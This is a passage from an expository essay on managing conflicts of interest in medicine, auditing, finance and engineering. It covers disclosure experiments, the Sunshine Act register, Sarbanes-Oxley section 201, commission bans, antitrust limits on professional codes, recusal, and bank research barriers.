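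Advisers who were rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left the estimators worse off, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel that exaggeration is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and found support for them. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it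 directly with unbiased advice. This supports the use of second opinions, although they cost much more than a written disclosure.

Clients may also distrust the advice and follow it anyway. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments which found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure on them to take it. In some of the experiments, people chose between two lotteries, and the adviser would earn a bonus if they took the worse one. Once they knew about the bonus, refusing the advice meant openly denying the adviser money.

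People may also feel that refusing amounts to an accusation, a worry the same researchers call "insinuation anxiety". Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a patient who is asked to join a drug trial in which the doctor has an interest. Refusing may seem to imply that the doctor is corrupt. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found the effect whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small. It was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In the 2013 experiments, the pressure to comply also fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

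Disclosure occasionally makes people more trusting. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that when bloggers disclosed a conflict, readers took the disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded, though less so if they stopped to think about it.

The results are more encouraging when advisers can avoid the conflict. In the three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), the prospect of disclosure led advisers to turn down conflicts so that they would have nothing to report. A doctor can refuse a speaking fee, so this finding applies to much of what appears in Open Payments. It applies less to a surgeon who earns more by operating than by waiting, because that conflict is part of the job.

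Reputation may also help. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), another experiment with coin jars, advisers competed for clients. The researchers concluded that such competition may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary, and that disclosure can still make matters worse. Their argument depends on clients finding out how good the advice was. People who guess the value of a jar can find out within minutes, but someone saving for a pension may wait thirty years, and a patient whose operation goes well may never learn whether it was needed.

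These are laboratory studies with small stakes, and they disagree. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments in which disclosure works best make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely believes in the treatment gives the patient no such clue. That criticism seems right for medicine, where honest bias is probably much more common than deliberate deceit. But the coin-jar study is also unlike medical practice, and it cannot show that real doctors exaggerate more after disclosing a fee. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain suggested that disclosure may help people who are already well informed and hurt those it is meant to protect. If so, disclosure suits a city hiring an engineer better than it suits a patient.

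### After Open Payments began

Researchers have used the national register to look for effects of disclosure outside the laboratory. They have found small changes in what companies pay and little sign that patients use the information.

In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) studied meals and travel that four large drug companies provided between 2012 and 2019. Massachusetts and Minnesota already had disclosure laws, so they compared these states with neighbouring states where the federal law introduced disclosure. In an average neighbouring state, the number of doctors who received meals fell by nearly 900 a year more than in Massachusetts, and the comparison with Minnesota gave almost the same figure. Spending on meals fell by about $47,000 a year relative to Minnesota. The fall relative to Massachusetts was larger but could have been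 chance. The main analysis found no clear change in travel.

Each of these comparisons rests on only 16 yearly figures. The researchers had data for the "before" period, 2012 and 2013, only because legal settlements had already forced these companies to publish their payments. The study therefore measures the effect of moving from partial to full disclosure, and moving from secrecy to disclosure might have had a larger effect.

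Other studies suggest that companies redistributed their payments among doctors. Deck and Tracy summarise work by Guo and colleagues, who found that the federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues found something similar in states with public disclosure laws, where payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Doctors can easily give up a free lunch they do not much want to stay off a public list, but those with large consulting contracts have more to lose by refusing, and their judgement is also at greater risk.

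The evidence on prescribing is mixed. Guo and Sriram found that the Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The reduction covered generic as well as branded drugs, so it is hard to say whether patients were better off. Since 2021 the federal law has also required companies to report payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which let researchers test its effects again. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 1.25 million clinicians to compare these newly covered groups with physicians, whose payments were already public. The generic share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more in the newly covered groups than among physicians, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically.

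Even that small positive effect appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between patients and for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021. In the raw averages, the generic share rose by 2.6 percentage points among physicians and by 2.3 among the newcomers. Generic drugs already made up 85 per cent of the newcomers' prescriptions, which left little room for improvement. On this evidence, a country should not adopt a register mainly to make prescribing cheaper.

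Patients have hardly used the register. Kanter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, analysed national surveys from 2014 and 2016 and found that more people knew the information was public, but no more knew whether their own doctor had taken money. Deck and Tracy report a study by Rose and colleagues in which sending the information directly to patients made them more aware of their doctors' ties to industry, but did not change how much they trusted the doctors or whether they kept their appointments. The patients may have weighed the information and not minded, or they may not have known what to do with it.

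### Declarations that do not match

Researchers can also use Open Payments to check doctors' own disclosures. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, looked up 149 physicians who had helped to write guidelines for American eye doctors and had declared no financial interests. Companies had reported payments to 81 of them, or 54 per cent. Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, checked the declarations of 1,380 authors who presented work at a 2019 conference of orthopaedic surgeons. Those of 482, or 35 per cent, did not match the register.

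*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found better disclosure in 21 articles on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of the 116 authors with relevant conflicts, 77 per cent had disclosed all of them, 10 per cent some and 13 per cent none.

These percentages measure different things. The eye study started with people who had declared nothing, so everyone found to have payments had disclosed none of them. The bowel study counted only payments relevant to the article. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a lunch from a company whose products had nothing to do with the paper, and some may be errors in the register. Even so, "nothing to declare" under a medical guideline is weaker evidence that there are no conflicts than a reader might assume.

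Unclear rules cause part of the problem. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Conflict of interest* (2026) identifies employees' failure to declare as the most prominent issue the authority has found in the NHS. This happens when organisations do not say clearly who has to declare. Their policies often apply to "decision makers" but rarely explain which employees those are. Scotland's new rule avoids this by covering everybody. Staff with no interests must say so, which makes a missing form easy to spot.

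### Who makes use of disclosures

The best argument for collecting disclosures, even if clients use them badly and patients barely look at them, is that other people use them. The chair of a guideline committee can ask a member to leave the room only if the chair knows about the member's consulting contract. Investigators also find it easier to prove that someone left a payment off a form than that the payment changed a decision, and they can check the form against a register of what companies paid.

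Researchers also need the data. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry*, linked the first year's payment records to the prescriptions of 725,169 clinicians in the public Medicare programme. Nearly half had received something. The median payment was $138 and the mean $1,750, because a small number of doctors received very large sums. Such data can help show whether gifts affect prescribing. Bone (2026), in *Industry gifts and payments can influence prescribing, Cochrane review finds*, reports a new review of the evidence on this question.

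The experiments raise a serious objection, since disclosure may harm the client who receives it. But that finding concerns advisers who know their client has been warned. If a hospital checks a surgeon's declaration and sends the patient to a colleague, it puts no pressure on the patient. If the patient needs to know about the conflict, the hospital can tell them, which should cause less embarrassment than hearing it from the surgeon.

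Registers also cost money. Cheng and colleagues cite a CMS estimate that American companies spend $180 million a year on complying with the Sunshine Act, a little over one per cent of the payments reported for 2025. That seems worth spending if journals, employers and regulators check the data, but not if the register exists mainly for patients to browse. Organisations cannot assume this checking will happen. Only 14 of the 31 medical policies that Tzortziou Brown and colleagues studied included a duty to report concerns about conflicts of interest.

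## Banning gifts, shareholdings, commissions and side services

An auditor may not own a single share in a company while auditing its accounts, even if the company and all its shareholders know and do not mind. Each of the four professions has some rules like this, which forbid an interest regardless of disclosure or consent. Most of these rules concern gifts, investments, commissions, and extra services that a firm sells to the client it is judging.

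With a ban, clients don't have to judge how much to discount biased advice, which the coin-jar experiments suggest they do badly. But the professional loses income, and clients may lose a service they wanted or have to pay for it another way.

### Auditors' investments and fees

IESBA's code and the SEC's rules both bar audit firms, members of the audit team and their immediate families from holding any direct financial interest in an audit client, however small. They bar indirect interests, such as a holding in a fund that owns some of the client's shares, only if they are material. Hardly anyone objects to this ban, because an auditor can sell a share within minutes and the client loses nothing. The AICPA's code, as Davis and Johnston described it in 2009, was slightly more flexible about gifts and let an auditor accept one from an audit client if its value was "clearly insignificant to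 the recipient".

Auditors also may not charge contingent fees, which depend on the result of the work. An auditor who earned a bonus if the client's shares sold well would gain from flattering accounts. Under the PCAOB's rule, a firm loses its independence if it provides any service to an audit client for a contingent fee or a commission. It cannot, for example, help the client claim a tax refund in return for a share of the refund.

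### Enron and section 201

Side services were much harder to ban because they had become so profitable. In the 1990s companies shopped around for cheap audits, and audit prices fell. Davis and Johnston describe how the largest accounting firms came to use audits to learn about clients' businesses and sell them consulting, which could bring in far more than the audit fee. The SEC under Arthur Levitt tried to restrict these consulting sales in 2000. After fierce opposition from some of the firms, it settled for narrower limits and a requirement that companies publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work.

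The energy company Enron disclosed in 2001 that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services that year. Andersen's accountants had met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to documents described by Fox News (2015), they considered the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was also earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that the risks were manageable. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had used such partnerships to keep losses and debts out of its accounts.

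CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. The fees alone don't prove him wrong. Without the consulting, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose, so a ban on side services would have removed only about half of its financial interest in keeping Enron happy. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up its US licences in 2002. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then other firms had bought most of the business.

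Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 forbids the auditor of a listed company to provide that company with any of the following during the audit engagement:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
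- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else the PCAOB decides to add

Several of these services would have the auditor checking the firm's own work. Others would make the auditor part of the client's management or an advocate for the client.

The list does not include tax work. As the Journal of Accountancy explained, an auditor may do it if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves. The PCAOB has since forbidden some tax work, including help with certain aggressive tax schemes and personal tax services for the executives who oversee the client's accounts. The SEC loosened some of the prohibitions when it wrote the detailed rules. For example, an audit firm may still value a client's property if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover the valuation. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi criticised the SEC's rules as less definitive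 than the Act. In Britain, by contrast, the audit regulator has since 2020 published a short list of services that auditors may sell to listed companies and other public-interest clients, and forbidden everything else.

### Whether side services make audits worse

The evidence that side services lower audit quality is weaker than the Enron case might suggest. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used newly published fee figures and found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing reported earnings. These companies were also more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with different measures and concluded that the result depended on the research design.

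Other researchers looked at events that are easier to interpret. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the company may not survive. Auditors who earned large non-audit fees were no less likely to give this warning. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for information systems or internal audit, both of which section 201 bans. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Fees for a miscellaneous group of other services were associated with more corrections.

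None of these studies could randomly assign side services to companies, and careful companies may buy different services than careless ones do. Measures such as later corrections also miss errors that nobody found. Still, if consulting fees had been corrupting audits on a large scale, the studies' results would probably agree more than they do.

The better argument for section 201 is that companies lose little under it. A company that wants a new accounting system can buy it from another firm, and investors who see an auditor selling consulting to its client have good reason to doubt the audit, whatever its quality. This argument is strongest for services that would leave the auditor checking its own work. It is weaker for tax advice, where the auditor's knowledge of the company may help, so Congress had some reason to let audit committees decide whether to allow it.

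### Doctors' investments, kickbacks and gifts

American health care has two federal bans on financial interests in referrals. The Stark law, which dates from 1989, forbids doctors to refer Medicare patients for certain services, including laboratory tests and scans, to a business in which they or their immediate family have a financial interest. The business may not bill Medicare for such a referral. In McMunigal's terms this is a pure risk rule, because it applies whatever the doctor's motives and whether or not the patient needs the test.

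The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for referrals or orders that a federal health programme pays for. Motive is central to the offence. A laboratory that pays a doctor $50 for each blood sample breaks the law. A drug company can pay a doctor a fair price for a useful lecture without breaking it, but may break it if the lecture is an excuse to reward the doctor for prescribing its drug.

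Both laws have many exceptions, because doctors have to earn a living and hospitals have to pay them. The most important exception to the Stark law lets doctors refer patients for many services within their own practice, so a group of orthopaedic surgeons can own a scanner and send its patients to it. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that doctors who began referring patients to their own scanners in 2009 made about 67 per cent more referrals for MRI and CT scans in 2010 than in 2008, while other doctors' referrals fell. Some may have bought a scanner because they expected to need more scans, but a rise of two thirds is hard to explain that way.

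Gifts from drug companies are often too small, or too loosely connected with any prescription, for prosecutors to treat as kickbacks. The AMA's code tells doctors to refuse cash of any amount from a company with a direct interest in how they treat patients, and any gift for which the giver expects something in return. They may accept a non-cash gift only if it has minimal value and directly benefits patients, a test that a free lunch for the doctor does not obviously meet.

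Some hospitals are stricter. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*, a review of such policies, reports that the University of California, Davis forbids its medical staff to accept even pens, mugs and drug samples from sales representatives. The review also warns that staff have to know the rules. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' policies on conflicts of interest.

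### Meals, sales visits and prescribing

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, tested whether small gifts to doctors affect what they prescribe. They linked the first five months of Open Payments data, from August to December 2013, to the Medicare prescriptions of 279,669 doctors. They studied four heavily prescribed brand-name drugs, each with alternatives in the same class. Companies had made 63,524 payments connected with these drugs, and 95 per cent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

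| Drug | Alternatives | Its average share of these prescriptions | Odds ratio after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Other statins, for cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 |
| Nebivolol | Other beta blockers, for blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Olmesartan | Other ACE inhibitors and ARBs, for blood pressure | 1.6% | 1.52 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Other SSRIs and SNRIs, for depression | 0.6% | 2.18 |

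The odds ratio compares doctors who received a single meal promoting the drug with doctors who received none. For desvenlafaxine, the odds of prescribing it rather than an alternative were more than twice as high among doctors who received one meal. The drug was rarely prescribed, so this would raise a 0.6 per cent share of prescriptions to only about 1.3 per cent. Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the drugs even more often.

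DeJong and colleagues stress that they found an association and cannot say the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives have good reason to take lunch to doctors who already like their product. The prescription data also cover all of 2013, so doctors wrote many of the prescriptions before the recorded meals.

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who had received payments from insulin makers in 2016 with similar doctors who had not. In 2017 the paid doctors' patients made about 58 more claims per doctor for long-acting insulin. But this gap had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so nearly all of it already existed in the year of the payments. Earlier payments may have helped to create it, or companies may have paid the doctors who prescribed the most.

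The results also depend on the gift and on what researchers measure. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, describes doctors who went to a company's symposium at a resort with all expenses paid. They prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often afterwards, while insisting that the trip had not influenced them. The review found no significant link between industry-paid lunches and requests to add a company's drug to a hospital's approved list.

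A ban is a better test because researchers can compare prescribing before and after it. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted visits by sales representatives in various ways. They compared 2,126 of the hospitals' doctors with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, using more than 16 million prescriptions from 2006 to 2012 (I.M. Matters, American College of Physicians, 2017). Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3 per cent of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 8.7 per cent in that share, or about 1.7 percentage points, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

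None of the hospitals banned sales visits completely, and the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Prescribing changed significantly at only some of the hospitals, mostly those that had limited both gifts and salespeople's access to doctors and had set out how they would enforce the rules. This is stronger evidence than the studies of meals, although the hospitals chose to adopt these policies and may have been encouraging cheaper prescribing in other ways at the same time.

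Bans also seem to affect prescribing more than disclosure does. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, another systematic review, cites a high-quality study in which gift restrictions reduced the use of new medicines more than disclosure policies did. That is good for patients only if the older drugs are as good, which is often but not always true. A hospital that bans sales lunches should find another way to tell its doctors about new drugs.

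### Commissions on financial products

In Britain, financial advisers used to earn most of their income from commissions paid by the companies whose products they recommended. A typical investment fund charged about 1.5 per cent a year, of which about 0.5 went to the adviser and 0.25 to the online platform that held the investment. Advisers had little reason to recommend a cheap fund that paid no commission, or to tell a client to pay off a credit card before investing. Since 31 December 2012, the Retail Distribution Review has required advisers who recommend investments to agree a fee with the client, and has banned the companies from paying them for new recommendations. The reform also required better qualifications, but it did not cover mortgages or most life insurance.

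The ban on commissions seems to have made advice less biased without making it cheap. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the FCA found that sales had shifted from products that used to pay high commissions to those that had paid little or none. Product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, and many funds now charged about 0.75 per cent. But advice had become more expensive for some clients. By 2020, the FCA found that clients paid an average of 2.4 per cent of their investment for initial advice and 0.8 per cent a year for continuing advice. Including charges on the investments themselves, the yearly total was about 1.9 per cent.

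Australia banned commissions on investment products in July 2013 but let advisers keep receiving those already agreed until 2021. It also exempted most life insurance, which allowed the regulator to compare ways of paying advisers. In 2014 the regulator checked 202 examples of life insurance advice. The advice failed to meet the legal standard in 45 per cent of cases where the adviser had earned a large commission at the start of the policy, compared with 7 per cent where the adviser was paid in some other way. Advisers who chose the large commissions may have been worse advisers anyway, so the commissions may not explain the whole gap. Australia later capped these commissions but did not ban them.

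A ban on commissions also doesn't help much when the adviser's employer makes the products. In 2018 the Australian regulator examined the country's five biggest banking and financial services groups. Their own products made up 21 per cent of the lists their advisers could choose from, but received 68 per cent of the money clients invested.

The main objection to bans is that fewer people get advice. The number of British advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and banks largely stopped advising customers with modest savings. The share of advice firms that asked new clients to have at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13 per cent in 2013 to 32 per cent in 2015, according to a review by the government and the FCA. A saver with £10,000 who might willingly have paid a hidden £300 commission will not pay the same amount as a direct fee.

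Supporters of the ban reply that the old advice was never free, and that some of it left clients worse off. They can also point out that the higher qualification requirements drove some advisers out of the industry, and that access has since improved a little. In the FCA's 2017 survey, about 6 per cent of British adults had received regulated advice in the previous year, compared with about 9 per cent in 2024. But there is no comparable figure from before the ban, so nobody can say how many people lost advice because of it.

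The reply is convincing about the quality of advice but does little to help the saver with £10,000. The FCA has kept its ban on commissions but has written rules that, from April 2026, let firms suggest products to groups of customers in similar circumstances, which is cheaper than individual advice. These firms can still favour their own products, so the risk shown by the Australian figures remains.

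### Suppliers and contingent fees in engineering

Engineers choose materials and equipment that other people pay for, as doctors choose drugs. The current NSPE code, revised in 2019, forbids engineers to accept money or anything else of value from a supplier for specifying its product. This includes free engineering designs, which Davis and Johnston compare to the free samples that drug companies give doctors. Engineers also may not accept commissions from contractors who deal with their clients on work for which the engineer is responsible. These bans apply even if the client consents. According to Davis and Johnston, this is because an engineer can easily refuse such payments and still do everything an engineer should do for the client and the public.

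The code bars engineers from accepting a contingent fee where "their judgment may be compromised". NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which answers members' questions, has had to decide when this applies. Its published opinion in a case about water bills also reviews earlier decisions. The board rejected a fee that an engineer would receive only if a study found a public works project feasible. It also rejected paying an expert witness a share of the damages, and paying an engineer to find mistakes in another engineer's design when the fee depended on the outcome of a lawsuit against that other engineer. In each case the engineer would have earned more by reaching one particular conclusion.

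But the board allowed an engineer to take a percentage of the money a client saved on its utility bills. It also allowed the fee in the water case, where a city offered an engineer a percentage of the extra revenue from finding customers it had failed to bill or had billed wrongly. The board reasoned that the work consisted of documenting faults, which left little room for interpretation, and that the city would benefit.

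The water decision is harder to defend than the one on utility savings. An engineer who earns a share of extra revenue has no financial reason to report customers who have paid too much. The board assumed that customers could appeal against a wrong bill, but someone who has been overcharged for years may not know it.

### What antitrust law stopped the professions from banning

Engineering codes used to forbid contingent fees altogether. Davis and Johnston explain that the ban ended in the 1970s, when antitrust cases against several professions established that such a rule could be an unreasonable restraint of trade. The NSPE then rewrote its rule to cover only fees that might compromise judgement.

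The best-known of these cases concerned a ban on competitive bidding. The American Society of Civil Engineers declared bidding on price unprofessional in 1949 (ASCE 2007). The NSPE adopted a similar rule in 1964, which barred its members from giving a client any price information before the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued the NSPE in 1972. The NSPE answered that bidding would drive down fees and tempt engineers to skimp on design, which would make buildings more expensive and could endanger the public.

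In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that it did not need to decide whether competition led to worse engineering, a question on which the trial court had made no finding. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so an association cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It pointed out that clients could still decide that quality mattered more than price and that an individual engineer could refuse to bid, but engineers could not agree to make that choice for every client.

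The decision barred the NSPE from even publishing an opinion that competitive bidding is unethical. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) lists the decision among several that limited self-regulation, including one in 1975 against a county bar association's minimum fees for lawyers. But governments could still impose similar rules. Since 1972 the Brooks Act has required federal agencies to choose engineers by qualifications and negotiate the price afterwards, which is close to what the NSPE wanted.

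The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, next objected to the AICPA's bans on accountants taking commissions and contingent fees. The AICPA's council voted 191 to 5 to give way, the Los Angeles Times reported in *CPA Group Votes to End Ban on Fees for Financial Planning*. Under the FTC's 1990 order, the association may forbid its members to take commissions or contingent fees from clients whose accounts they audit or review, or to charge contingent fees for preparing tax returns. It must allow all other contingent fees, and other commissions if the accountant discloses them.

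As one example of the harm done by the old rules, the FTC said they stopped accountants from both preparing a consumer's financial plan and taking commissions from the companies whose products the consumer bought. Britain and Australia banned much the same arrangement about twenty years later. The FTC was concerned with competition between advisers and treated disclosure as sufficient protection. The British and Australian regulators had concluded that savers did not use disclosures well enough to protect themselves, and the experiments on disclosure suggest they were right.

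Some people also blame antitrust enforcement for what happened to auditing in the 1990s, because it encouraged accounting firms to compete for growth. An abstract on PYMNTS, for a paper based on government records, calls the cases a "profound misapplication of the antitrust laws". The criticism has some merit, but the 1990 order let the AICPA keep its bans for audit clients and did not require Andersen to sell consulting to Enron.

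Professions that want to ban a source of income therefore have to show that the ban protects judgement, not just fees. The wider the ban, the harder this is. A legislature has much more freedom, and Congress did not have to satisfy the Sherman Act when it prohibited a list of services in 2002. State licensing boards have less freedom than they once seemed to. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by members of the profession it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

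### Choosing between a ban and disclosure

Davis and Johnston draw two conditions from the engineering codes for tolerating a conflict after disclosure. Avoiding the conflict must be impossible or unreasonably difficult, and the people who rely on the engineer's judgement must be able to protect themselves once they know about it. By this standard, a ban on suppliers' gifts is easy to justify, because an engineer can refuse a gift at once and the client loses nothing. But an engineer who works for both a city and its contractor may be the only local expert on a particular type of bridge. In that case, disclosure and the city's consent are enough, as long as only the city's money is at risk.

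Investors in a listed company cannot negotiate with its auditor, and most will never read the fee figures. The auditor can easily do without the client's shares and, at some cost, without its consulting contracts. Both facts favour a ban. The case for banning commissions on investments is less clear. Savers also protect themselves badly, but some lose access to advice when commissions end, so a ban needs to come with another way for people with little money to get help.

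The hardest conflicts are those that people can neither avoid nor guard against. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has such a conflict. Banning the fee would mean paying the surgeon another way, and a salary brings its own temptation to do too little. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have the same kind of problem, and no code can forbid their fee unless somebody else pays for the audit.

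## Recusal, separation within firms, rotation and waiting periods

A cardiologist who advises the maker of a heart valve may also be one of the few people who know how well the valve works. Banning the advisory work could deprive patients of some of that knowledge, so professions often allow the work but exclude the cardiologist from the decision about the valve. A person can withdraw from a single decision (recusal), or work behind an information barrier that separates them from colleagues with a conflicting interest. Rotation replaces a professional after some years with the same client. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before judging a former employer, or before joining an organisation they have judged. These measures are milder than a ban, but their failures are harder to spot because the person with the conflict usually stays close enough to influence the result.

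### Recusal

Many engineers in private practice also serve on public bodies such as planning boards. Rule II.4.d of the NSPE code forbids them from taking part in the body's decisions about services they or their firms offer or provide. Rule II.4.e is stricter and bars a firm's engineers from seeking or accepting any contract from a public body if a principal or officer of the firm is a member of that body.

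Staying out of the decision is not always enough. In one case, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who wanted work from a city but would have had no part in awarding it. The board thought he was too close to the city and could still influence the choice, so it would be unethical for the city even to consider him. In an older case, the board told engineers to keep out of "any degree of consideration" of work they might get. The code then barred them from "considerations or actions", whereas the current rule covers only "decisions". Read literally, the current rule might let an engineer argue for a project and leave before the vote.

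The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines together, following the procedures in the AHA's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025). Employees and directors of drug and device companies cannot join a guideline panel. Other experts with relevant ties can join and discuss everything, but they may not vote on recommendations that their ties affect. A tie to the maker of a competing product also counts. Panels that wrote heart guidelines for the US government had a similar rule, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest*. Members had to state their ties aloud before joining a discussion.

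The AHA and ACC check that members follow the rule. Panels vote confidentially in writing, and the chair and a staff adviser review the votes for members who should have abstained. The published guideline lists the recusals. Staff also search Open Payments every six months for ties that members have not declared.

Members who recuse themselves from a vote can still influence it. A respected specialist may persuade ten colleagues and then abstain. In the Hydrolevel affair, John James had suggested the warning paragraph that kept customers wary. The AHA and ACC let the chair send out anyone who seems to exert undue influence, but the chair has to notice it first, and undue influence can look just like helpful expertise. Two signs of failure are easier to see from outside: a guideline that lists many consulting fees and hardly any recusals, and a recommendation drafted by someone who could not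 vote on it.

### Barriers inside a bank

Large banks employ analysts who advise investors which shares to buy, and investment bankers who earn fees by helping companies sell shares. During the dot-com boom, twelve firms published biased research to win favour with banking clients. The resulting cases led to the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which courts approved in 2003 and 2004. The first ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million to provide their customers with independent research.

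The settlement also barred bankers from deciding what analysts were paid or which companies they covered, and barred analysts from helping to pitch for banking business. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) lists strict information barriers and standard disclosures among the other requirements. Analysts and bankers could generally discuss business with each other only when a chaperone was present, usually someone from the legal or compliance department.

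Studies found that recommendations became less biased afterwards, at least at the firms that had settled. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) found that, after the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with the companies they covered were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. Recommendations in general also became less informative. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias fell substantially at the banks in the settlement but persisted at large banks outside it. New industry-wide rules applied to both groups, so those rules alone seem to have achieved little. But the settling banks had also paid large fines and suffered bad publicity, and the study cannot separate the effect of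 the barriers from that of the punishment.

The settlement's special restrictions no longer apply. A court relaxed some of them in 2010, and the remaining banks asked for release from the rest in 2025. The SEC agreed on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the federal court in New York has since approved the change. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the banks argued later rules had made the restrictions unnecessary. The main one, FINRA's Rule 2241, adopted in 2015, still requires information barriers and forbids bankers to review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, but it does not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts.

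Arthur Levitt, the former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts might become corrupt again. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement. He added that the settlement had not prevented misconduct at several firms bound by it, which were among those FINRA punished in 2014 because their analysts had improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares.

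Cook is defending his own organisation's rule, but the example is fair. It shows that a barrier can fail without that being a reason to remove it. The study by Corwin and colleagues gives some reason to worry, because the industry-wide rules of the time did not work well at firms outside the settlement. Rule 2241 is stricter than those rules. Once researchers can compare recommendations from before and after 2025, it should become clearer whether the rule works as well as the settlement did.

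Cook also says that the SEC and FINRA brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. Perhaps the banks mostly obeyed it, or regulators found their own rules easier to use. In either case, someone needs to test the barrier, for instance by reading a sample of messages between the two departments. If a bank's records show no blocked messages or refused requests for years, its compliance staff may not be looking. Outsiders can check whether the bank rates its own clients more favorably than other banks do.

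American lawyers generally do not rely on such barriers. Davis and Johnston explain that one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for every lawyer in the firm. If the same principle applied to banks, a bank that sold a company's shares could not publish research on that company. Investors would be safer from biased research but would lose some of the research they have now. Cook cites a 2022 study by SEC staff which found that fewer analysts were covering companies, particularly small ones.

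### Rotating auditors

Rotation rules address the familiarity threat by limiting how many years auditors can work for the same client. Most apply to individual partners in an audit firm, but the European Union also applies them to the firm itself.

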